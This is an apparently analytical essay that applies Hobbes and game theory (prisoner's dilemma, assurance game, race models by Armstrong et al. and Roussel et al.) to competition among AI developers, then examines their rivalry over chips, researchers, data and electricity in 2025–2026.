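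Judged by what each developer risked, the cases do not all point the same way:

- The delay of Mythos counts against the comparison. It lasted four months, rivals kept advancing, and Anthropic says that it gave up part of its lead. The case would be stronger if the company had stopped using the models itself, or had not had a lead to spend.
- The postponed pretraining also counts against it, though less so far. No incident forced the decision and it affects development, but it is short, and much of the work also protects Anthropic's own secrets.
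- The joint tests of 2025 count against the idea that rivals distrust each other completely. They are no evidence about whether a developer can afford to slow down.
- The pauses that followed incidents, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, are close to neutral. Self-interest is enough to explain them, although the September pause shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some loss without knowing what its rivals would do.
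- The Frontier Model Forum and the shared technical standards are neutral, because members of a wartime alliance would have the same reasons to take part.

The evidence is therefore strong enough to show that a developer can slow down somewhat even if the others don't, but not that it could do so for long. The pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, and the four months of Mythos came when Anthropic was ahead.

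A developer that held back for a long time at its own expense while its rivals visibly advanced, and survived, would show that Hobbes's prediction of ruin is wrong for companies like it. It would have to stop its largest training runs for perhaps a year, which is longer than the gap between the leading American companies, and stop using its newest models to build better ones. Outsiders would have to be able to confirm that it had done so, and at least one rival would have to release clearly more capable models in the meantime. The developer would then have to keep enough customers, staff and money to carry on.

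If a developer instead went bankrupt after pausing for a year, that would prove less, because many businesses that fall behind go bankrupt, even under good laws. It would support the comparison with a Hobbesian state of nature only if rivals had taken the developer's property by theft or force and no authority could stop them. Anthropic's delay could become a partial test if Amodei extends it well beyond January and OpenAI or a Chinese developer moves clearly ahead.

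## Which game the developers are playing

A developer that delays a model without knowing what its rivals will do takes a risk whose size depends on what those rivals want. Some might race even if they knew the developer was holding back, so the delay would only give them time. Others might be racing because they expect everyone else to, and might slow down too if they could see the delay. Hobbes wrote about both sorts of people. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to try to work out which sort his argument needs.

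Game theory assumes that players pursue their goals consistently, but it doesn't assume that those goals are sensible. Someone acting out of hatred can be rational in this sense, as Eggers (2011) notes in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*.

### What a developer would do if it trusted its rival

In a simple case, two developers each choose between racing and caution, which means holding a model back until it seems safe. Neither knows what the other will choose. Their choices have four possible results, and the games that scholars have found in Hobbes differ in how the players rank them.

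| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both cautious | Both race | Cautious alone |
| Assurance game | Both cautious | Race alone | Both race | Cautious alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both cautious | Cautious alone | Both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual caution. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) reports that John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of this game and that David Gauthier compared it to the problem of international disarmament. Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* supports this reading, since everyone there would prefer peace to a life of fear, yet the reasonable course is to attack.

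The prisoner's dilemma fits less well with Hobbes's remark that some people "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". These people attack because they can't be sure their neighbours will stay peaceful, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would attack even if they were sure. *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Piirimäe 2006) separates the two preferences that the game requires. A player must prefer fighting to being the only peaceful one, and must also prefer attacking a peaceful neighbour to living in peace with him. Hobbes plainly attributes the first preference to everyone, but the second only to some people.

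Many arguments for racing to build AI overlook the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The think tank warned that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Even if the think tank is right about China, it has shown only that stopping alone is a bad result, which is also true in an assurance game. To establish a prisoner's dilemma, it would have to show that each side would keep racing after the other had reliably stopped. The forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a popular version of the same reasoning,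 that if we do not build advanced AI, somebody worse will.

Moehler (2009) argues for the assurance game in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. Hobbes places the law about keeping covenants after the law about giving up the right to everything. Moehler infers from this order that people without a government mainly lack assurance that others will join them in laying down their rights, and that compliance becomes a problem only once society exists. In his example, a person gains 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 from cheating a cooperator and nothing when both cheat, and loses 2 by cooperating alone. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance that the other person will cooperate is at least two-thirds.

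Schaefer and Sohn object that this game does not make war inevitable, whereas Hobbes thought he had shown that it was. Mutual peace is an equilibrium in an assurance game, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. If people could talk, or act one after the other, they might well settle on peace. Eggers had already considered this difficulty. He argues that someone facing death will choose whatever rules out the worst result, which is being attacked unprepared, and that only attacking does so.

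Eggers's argument works less well for AI developers. A company that fears a dangerous system more than bankruptcy has to weigh probabilities, because racing cannot rule out the worst result when the company's own system might cause the disaster.

Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna read the state of nature as a game of chicken, in which a person would rather submit than fight. Eggers thinks this misreads Hobbes, because someone who waits for an attack may die before he can submit. Chicken may describe AI companies better. If two companies racing carelessly would probably cause a disaster, each might prefer to let the other win. Each would then have a reason to appear reckless, hoping its rival would give way.

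### Moderates, dominators and the goods they fight over

Eggers agrees with Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker that no single game covers every encounter in the state of nature. Two dominators, who would rather conquer than live in peace, play a prisoner's dilemma, while two moderates, who prefer peace, play an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, they play a mixture of the two called the assurance dilemma. The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate has to attack too, and both end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

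A moderate often cannot tell which type it has met. In 2015 Hun Chung published a model of the state of nature in which players are unsure of one another's type and use Bayes's rule to update their estimates as new evidence arrives. As Schaefer and Sohn explain, Chung finds that the only equilibrium is for everyone to attack if there are enough dominators, or if people value their own lives highly enough. The more people value their lives, the fewer dominators it takes to start a war in a population that mostly wants peace.

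Schaefer and Sohn think that even Chung gives dominators too large a part. Hobbes argues for anticipation before he mentions people who enjoy conquest, and he introduces them with the word "also". Schaefer and Sohn doubt that Hobbes's people value life without limit, since he says elsewhere that great suffering can make death seem a good. In their own model, people care to different degrees about how much they have compared with others, and uncertainty about how much others care is enough to destroy trust. In Peter Vanderschraaf's computer simulations, where players learned from experience, even a tiny share of dominators eventually led the moderates to attack too, but peace did not break down without dominators.

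If Vanderschraaf is right, a race among AI developers needs at least one company that would press ahead even if it knew its rivals were cautious. Schaefer and Sohn's account would allow a race to start without such a company, provided that developers care about being ahead and are unsure how much the others care about it.

Eggers argues that moderates are afraid because two people sometimes compete for a good that both need to survive and cannot share, such as the only food in reach during a famine. Giving it up means certain death, so both fight and only one survives. He calls this a zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is not an option. Such contests need not be common, since temporary shortages in a few places would be enough to make everyone wary. People might then attack even peaceful neighbours to build up reserves before the next shortage.

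Most commercial contests are less severe, because a developer that loses a customer or a government contract can look for another. Eggers finds that when the good is not vital, moderates will give it up to avoid a fight, and fights occur only between two dominators. His account of fear would apply to AI only if there were something that every developer needs to survive and only one can have.

### How much suspicion starts a race

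Fear alone can turn a moderate developer into a racer. Suppose it values the outcome at 4 if both developers are cautious, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it is cautious alone. These are the preferences of an assurance game.

Let *p* be the probability this developer assigns to its rival being cautious. Its expected payoff is 4*p* if it is cautious and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it races. Caution is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. The developer therefore stays cautious as long as it thinks its rival is at least as likely to be cautious as to race.

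Suppose that being left behind would ruin the developer, so that being cautious alone is worth −8 instead of 0. Caution is then worth 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 8. This is at least as good as racing only if 12*p* − 8 ≥ 1 + 2*p*, so the threshold is 0.9. The developer wants peace as much as before, but it now races if it thinks the chance that its rival is a dominator is more than 10 per cent. If it values being left behind at −*k*, the threshold is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. This is a small version of Chung's result about people who value their lives very highly.

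Suspicion can also spread among developers that are not equally afraid. In a large group, for example, 5 per cent might be dominators, who want to race even against a cautious rival. Another 10 per cent might be anxious moderates, who race unless they are 96 per cent sure that a rival will be cautious, and the rest might be ordinary moderates, who need to be 90 per cent sure. Each developer knows these shares but not which rival it will face. The ordinary moderates could tolerate 5 per cent of dominators, but the anxious ones cannot, so they race. This raises the share of likely racers to 15 per cent, which is too high for the ordinary moderates, so they race too. The whole group ends up racing, even though 95 per cent of its members are moderates.

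The example so far leaves out the danger that AI might pose to everyone. Suppose that if either developer races, both suffer an additional expected loss of 5 from accidents or loss of control. A developer's outcome is then worth 4 if both are cautious, −2 if it races alone, −4 if both race and −13 if only its rival races. The threshold for staying cautious falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so a developer needs far less confidence that its rival will also be cautious.

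For a shared loss of any size *c*, caution brings 4*p* − (8 + *c*)(1 − *p*) and racing brings 1 + 2*p* − *c*. Setting caution at or above racing and simplifying gives

*p* ≥ 9/(10 + *c*).

A larger shared loss always lowers the threshold, because racing against a cautious rival now creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. But the threshold never reaches zero, because a developer that is certain its rival will race expects the loss whatever it does, and would still rather race than fall behind. If a second racer added more than 9 to the loss, however, the developer would do better to stay cautious even when its rival races.

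The formula assumes that both developers believe in the loss. If only one does, its own threshold falls to 0.6 but its rival's stays at 0.9. The developer that believes in the loss must then worry that its rival will race, even if the rival has peaceful preferences, because the rival sees no danger. Believing in the loss can also change what a dominator prefers. A dominator that values racing alone at 5, instead of the moderate's 3, would value it at 0 if it expected a shared loss of 5, and would then prefer mutual caution. The same company could therefore behave like a moderate or a dominator depending on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

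### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

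A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability lies between 0 and some maximum, and the higher that maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

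When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

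Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
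| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous here. A team that discovers it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

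This finding is compatible with the idea that information helps moderates trust each other, because it concerns a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues look at knowledge of who is ahead, and they give every team the same preferences, so there are no hidden dominators to discover. A developer could race harder after learning that its rival was close behind, or slow down after learning that its rival was sincerely willing to stop. Published test scores are evidence of a rival's capability, but not of the intentions a moderate needs to know about.

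The model also leaves out much of the danger that worries people today. At full enmity, it assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a rival, so a team that expects to lose has little to fear from a disaster.

### When a state would gain by pausing

In a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model a race in which disaster can be much worse than losing. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, it has no risk of losing control.

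In the preprint's model, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state. A safe defeat is worth less, depending on the size of the winner's advantage, and loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by an amount *C*. The outcome also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on technological uncertainty, which makes a given lead less decisive.

The formulas give two turning points for *C* when two equally capable states regard defeat as worth nothing and technological uncertainty is low. If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, as in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. They also fall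 if defeat is less bad.

Unequal states can make different choices. A frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice pauses when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, to avoid a catastrophe that would spoil its likely victory. In that range the weaker state races, because it sees little hope otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Above 3.6, the weaker state pauses too.

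These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes of comparable severity, but the questions were not about a race between two states. Two of the preprint's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition. Their affiliation does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the choice of figures.

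Roussel and colleagues also argue that belief in the danger is spreading, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and because, in the model, public worry matters only if it changes how the governments see the danger.

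Other researchers disagree about which game states are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and they call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Roussel and colleagues say their model combines both games and accounts for early profits and beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the shared loss is and who believes in it, as in the worked example.

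### Many rounds and many rivals

These models have each side choose once, but developers release new models several times a year and can respond to what others did last time. Repetition may give even a dominator a reason to hold back. Suppose that in each round it gets 5 points for racing alone, 4 if both sides are cautious and 1 if both race, and that its rival would respond to a single breach by racing in every later round. If it races now, it gets 5 points once and then 1 in each later round, while mutual caution would give it 4 every round. Caution is the better choice if the chance of another round is always more than a quarter.

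This makes cooperation possible but not certain. Schaefer and Sohn point out that when a prisoner's dilemma has no fixed end and players care enough about the future, both lasting peace and lasting war can be equilibria. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Developers may well disagree about how many rounds are left. If a company thinks AI will soon automate AI research and give the winner a permanent lead, it may see the next round as the last one that matters. Its rivals' threat to race later would then do little to restrain it. Repetition is more reassuring to a company that expects decades of steady progress with several competitors.

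More competitors usually make matters worse, because a developer that stays cautious has to trust every one of them to do the same. The moderate developer described earlier needs to be 90 per cent sure that no rival will race and leave it behind. If each rival independently has a 95 per cent chance of being cautious, the moderate can stay cautious against one or two rivals. With three, the chance that all are cautious falls to about 86 per cent, so it races.

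Roussel and colleagues add that states are not single players. Leaders compete for office, and American presidents face elections every four years, so a government may put winning the next election ahead of the country's long-term interests. A company's founders, investors and researchers can also want different things, so it is harder for outsiders to tell which game the company is playing.

### What would change a developer's choice

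In a prisoner's dilemma, promises and good intentions are not enough, because each side gains by racing against a cautious rival. The usual remedy is a penalty. For example, a dominator might value racing alone at 5, mutual caution at 4, mutual racing at 1 and being cautious alone at −8. A reliable penalty of 2 for racing would make it prefer mutual caution to racing alone, but it would still race if it expected its rival to. A penalty above 9 would make caution its better choice whatever its rival did. Unless its penalties are very heavy, a government may therefore also need to convince each developer that the others will obey.

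Moderates in an assurance game need credible information about one another more than they need punishment, because each would stop if it could confirm that its rival had stopped. Making falling behind less frightening also helps. If being cautious alone were worth −2 instead of −8, a moderate with no shared loss to consider would need to be 75 per cent sure that its rival would be cautious, instead of 90 per cent. An agreement to share some of the benefits of AI with those who come second might achieve this.

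Information cannot settle a zero-sum contest over a vital good, since both sides already know that only one can have it. Eggers notes that a sovereign can still help by protecting the owner from attack. People who expect to keep what they produce will also produce more, so there are fewer desperate shortages to cause fights.

### Evidence about what developers prefer

Developers' statements that they would slow down if others did don't show whether they are moderates or dominators, since a dominator would also have reason to say this to get its rivals to relax. Support for a binding law is also ambiguous, because players in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game prefer mutual caution to mutual racing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests for tighter rules in November 2026 therefore fit either game. Opposition to a law that would certainly bind everyone would be more informative. It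 might mean that a company thinks the danger is small and prefers mutual racing to mutual caution, in which case neither game describes its preferences.

Better evidence would come from how a company behaves when it knows that its rivals are holding back and cannot quickly resume. A moderate would slow down too, while a dominator would try to pull ahead. OpenAI's public pause in August 2026 offered a brief test, and Anthropic held back at about the same time, as a moderate would. But both companies had just had serious incidents, and OpenAI's pause was too short and limited to give a rival much opportunity.

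Investigators could learn more from a company's internal plans than from its public statements. They could look for instructions on what to do if a competitor paused, and for the reasons executives gave one another for wanting to be first. A plan to use the pause for safety work would suggest a moderate, and a plan to hire the competitor's staff and start a larger training run would suggest a dominator. Investigators would have to examine several companies, because evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are moderates would not show how xAI, Meta or Alibaba would respond.

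## Competition for chips, people, data and energy

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists competition as the first of three causes of quarrel. It concerns things that two people "cannot both enjoy". AI developers all need chips, skilled people, data and electricity, which are all scarce. But scarcity supports the comparison with a state of nature only if developers take these things without the owner's consent and nobody can stop them.

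### Chips and data centres

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Most of the money goes on chips and the data centres that hold them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Even rich companies can't always get computing capacity on time. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering it.

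Memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, are especially scarce. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* reports that KB Securities, a South Korean broker, expects demand for DRAM, the main kind of memory, to grow by 25 per cent in 2027 and supply by only 18 per cent, so that major customers get about 70 per cent of what they want. Some memory chips cost ten times as much as they did a year ago, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*.

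The manufacturers choose who gets the chips and favour buyers who commit early. Contracts now run for up to five years, and customers may have to pay 25 to 30 per cent in advance. Carl Kawaja, a fund manager, recalled Elon Musk saying that, when trying to buy from Samsung, he offered a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories. By Musk's account, Samsung's chairman replied each time that everyone else was offering the same and asked what else he could do.

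Thieves have stolen memory chips to resell them, but this is ordinary crime, not war between developers. Suppliers breaking their agreements with customers comes closer to Hobbes's state of nature. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes military communications equipment, learned that its supplier had given the servers it ordered to a "more important order". It found replacements at three smaller manufacturers, for an extra $2,000 and some additional testing.

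The trading firm XTX Markets says that Dell agreed to supply servers for about $549 million and later asked for at least $62 million more. XTX's Finnish unit sued in Ireland's High Court, where Dell is contesting the claims. A supplier that asks for more than the agreed price may be abusing its bargaining power, but the customer can buy elsewhere or go to court.

### Researchers and engineers

A researcher can work full time for only one developer, so two rivals cannot both enjoy the same researcher's full-time work. The right people are worth a great deal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Only certain skills are scarce, however. Finance.ua notes that Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 workers while it was spending heavily on AI.

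In the summer of 2025, Meta began building a new AI group by hiring from its rivals. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people could expect anything like that. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

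Companies also hire whole teams through acqui-hires, in which a large company pays a smaller one mainly to get its staff. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. A month later, OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, fell through. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed at Windsurf, which had lost its leaders. The start-up Cognition bought the company a few days later.

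The competition for people continued in January 2026, when two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, went back to OpenAI.

Windsurf's remaining employees had some reason to feel that Google had raided them, but the people who moved in these deals chose to go, and many became much richer. Hobbes, by contrast, says that people who compete for gain use violence to become "masters of other men's persons". In chapter 24 of *Leviathan*, he treats labour as a commodity that people can exchange like any other. California law protects that exchange by voiding most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

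The law forbids employees to take trade secrets with them when they leave. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. If the claim were true, the hiring would be an attempt at seizure, but xAI responded by suing in federal court.

### Data and copied abilities

Data differs from chips and people because two developers can train on the same book. But Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that developers could use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers therefore compete for permission to use material that is private or whose owners object. OpenAI signed a licence with the newspaper publisher News Corp in 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

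Developers took much of their data and argued about payment afterwards. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement was still pending in June 2026, according to Machine Heart's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*.

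This is the clearest case of taking without consent in the AI industry, but Anthropic took the books from authors and publishers, not from a rival developer. The authors could also sue in a court with the power to make a much richer opponent pay.

Developers also accuse one another of taking their models' abilities through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers and so acquires some of its abilities at a much lower cost. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of trying to extract its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and said that, by its own count, they had used around 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

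Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI labs that train on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, but nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from such labs.

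Some of the companies that copied Claude may have paid for access, and Anthropic still has the model, but it loses part of the lead that the model gave it. Anthropic can close the copiers' accounts, and in the United States it can also sue. Companies in China that use distillation are beyond the reach of American courts, and they are the closest parallel in the AI race to Hobbes's invader, who comes to take a crop that someone else planted.

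### Electricity

Companies have asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect large new users, most of them data centres, that would draw a total of 474 gigawatts. This is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The figure exaggerates the shortage, partly because some companies file more than one request for the same project. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

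In Texas, the state decides which data centres may connect to the grid and on what terms. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the grid and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT, the grid operator, then delayed its review of a group of projects known as Batch Zero (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. He also told the utility commission to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

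The short halt ended on 16 November, when the state's environmental agency resumed its reviews before ERCOT had published any findings. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. Another halt may follow, because Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, has promised a moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

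Developers have not tried to force their way onto the grid. Kern finds that the projects making progress mostly have their own power supply, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft. Local residents are more likely than rival developers to lose out. Rents have risen by almost 50 per cent in Abilene, where Oracle has delivered most of a very large campus, and people near the SpaceX site worry about their electricity bills and water. But residents can vote, and a 2025 state law requires large new users to accept having their power cut off in an emergency.

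Hobbes says in chapter 24 that distributing land and goods is the sovereign's task. Texas is doing this for electricity, though not very consistently.

### What happens to the losers

AI developers mostly compete for these resources by buying them, at prices the sellers accept. A developer that loses a batch of chips or a researcher to a higher bidder still has its money, its models and the rest of its staff, whereas a farmer in Hobbes's state of nature could lose everything.

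High prices also lead manufacturers to produce more. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four new memory plants in South Korea, according to 박 (2026), in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*. The industry's capacity to make DRAM should grow by half between 2026 and 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of a later glut. AI developers have less reason to fight over scarce memory if they expect supply to grow soon.

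However, new plants take more than three years to build, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A developer that thinks the next two years will decide the race cannot wait for new plants. It has a reason to secure more chips than it needs now, as people in Eggers's account build up reserves before a famine. It does so peacefully, by signing contracts, but each contract leaves fewer chips for everyone else, and households pay more for phones and games consoles.

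### Rivals who supply and own one another

Developers also depend on their rivals. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to*, Google competes with Anthropic to sell AI models, but has invested about $23 billion in it and committed $20 billion more, tied to performance targets. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's computing power by 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. Google also sells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, to help sell its AI chips.

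Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. It has invested about $18 billion and will receive at least $110 billion for computing power by 2036. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, will receive at least $44.9 billion. All three companies build or sell models that compete with Claude, and their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

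The link with SpaceX is more surprising, because xAI's Grok is a direct competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to ITPro's *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that later agreements raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion by 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That monthly rate comes to about $37 billion a year, two-fifths of what SpaceX plans to invest in 2026.

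These arrangements give each company a reason to want its rivals to stay in business. If Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose a customer, a product and a large investment. The arrangements also give the suppliers some power over Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement that either side could cancel. Musk could therefore cut off a rival's computing power at an awkward moment, though SpaceX would lose the rent.

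### "No place for industry"

Hobbes writes that in the state of nature there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". If AI developers were in that state, they and their investors should be reluctant to fund anything large, slow to build and impossible to move.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. About 35 per cent of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on data centres, and the company told investors that these have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. Outside lenders also fund AI infrastructure. In one deal, a company created to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic raised $35 billion.

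The builders worry mainly about having too few customers. Amodei said early in 2026 that if demand grew more slowly than he had planned for, "then you go bankrupt". Shareholders worry too, and the four big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results. This fear of weak demand differs from that of a farmer in the state of nature, who fears that someone will steal the harvest.

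But fear can also lead people to build. Hobbes's kings spent heavily on forts, and a company may order a data centre because it is afraid of what a rival will do with a bigger one, so we can't tell from the amount spent whether developers are afraid or confident. Lenders' willingness to finance chips is better evidence, because lenders don't need to win the race and would not finance chips that a rival could seize. Investment on this scale therefore shows that property is secure where the data centres stand, but not that developers trust one another's intentions. Hobbes himself thought that industry could flourish inside countries whose rulers were at war.

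### Whether the lead itself can be shared

A defender of the comparison can accept that developers buy their chips honestly but argue that chips are only a means of getting ahead, and two companies cannot both be ahead. If the leader's advantage compounds, because its AI can build the next one faster than anyone else can, the contest is zero-sum and buying chips resembles buying arms, even though every supplier sells willingly.

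Anthropic's plans give this reply some support. thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that the core of its business is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An older argument does not depend on AI improving itself. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which reviews work up to January 2023, warn that large upfront costs and economies of scale could leave AI to a few well-funded organisations. But the market would still be divided among those few.

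Faster research does not necessarily make a lead permanent. Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month, and one is six months ahead. When a developer reaches 100 units, its AI takes over enough of the research to double its pace. The leader reaches 100 first and is at 112 six months later, when its rival reaches 100. From then on, both gain two units a month. The gap in capability has doubled from 6 units to 12, but the rival still needs only six months to reach the leader's current level.

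To turn a lead into a lasting victory, the leader would have to slow its rival down or do something decisive while the gap was wide. It might use the income from a better model to outbid the rival for chips, so contracts that look harmless now could matter later. Distillation, however, lets followers catch up more cheaply. The leader could prevent that by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it.

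Shareholding makes the prize easier to divide. If Anthropic won the race, Google would share in the profits but not in the decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", and thezvi names Google and Amazon among the holders. Holding these shares helps if the prize is money, but they are worth much less if the prize is control over a technology that governments and armies depend on.

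The companies' behaviour also suggests that they do not all expect one permanent winner. SpaceX's rental of 220,000 chips to a competitor would be very strange if SpaceX believed that whoever led in 2028 would lead for ever. SpaceX might have more chips than its own models can use, or it might need the money, but the rental is still hard to reconcile with a fight over a single vital good.

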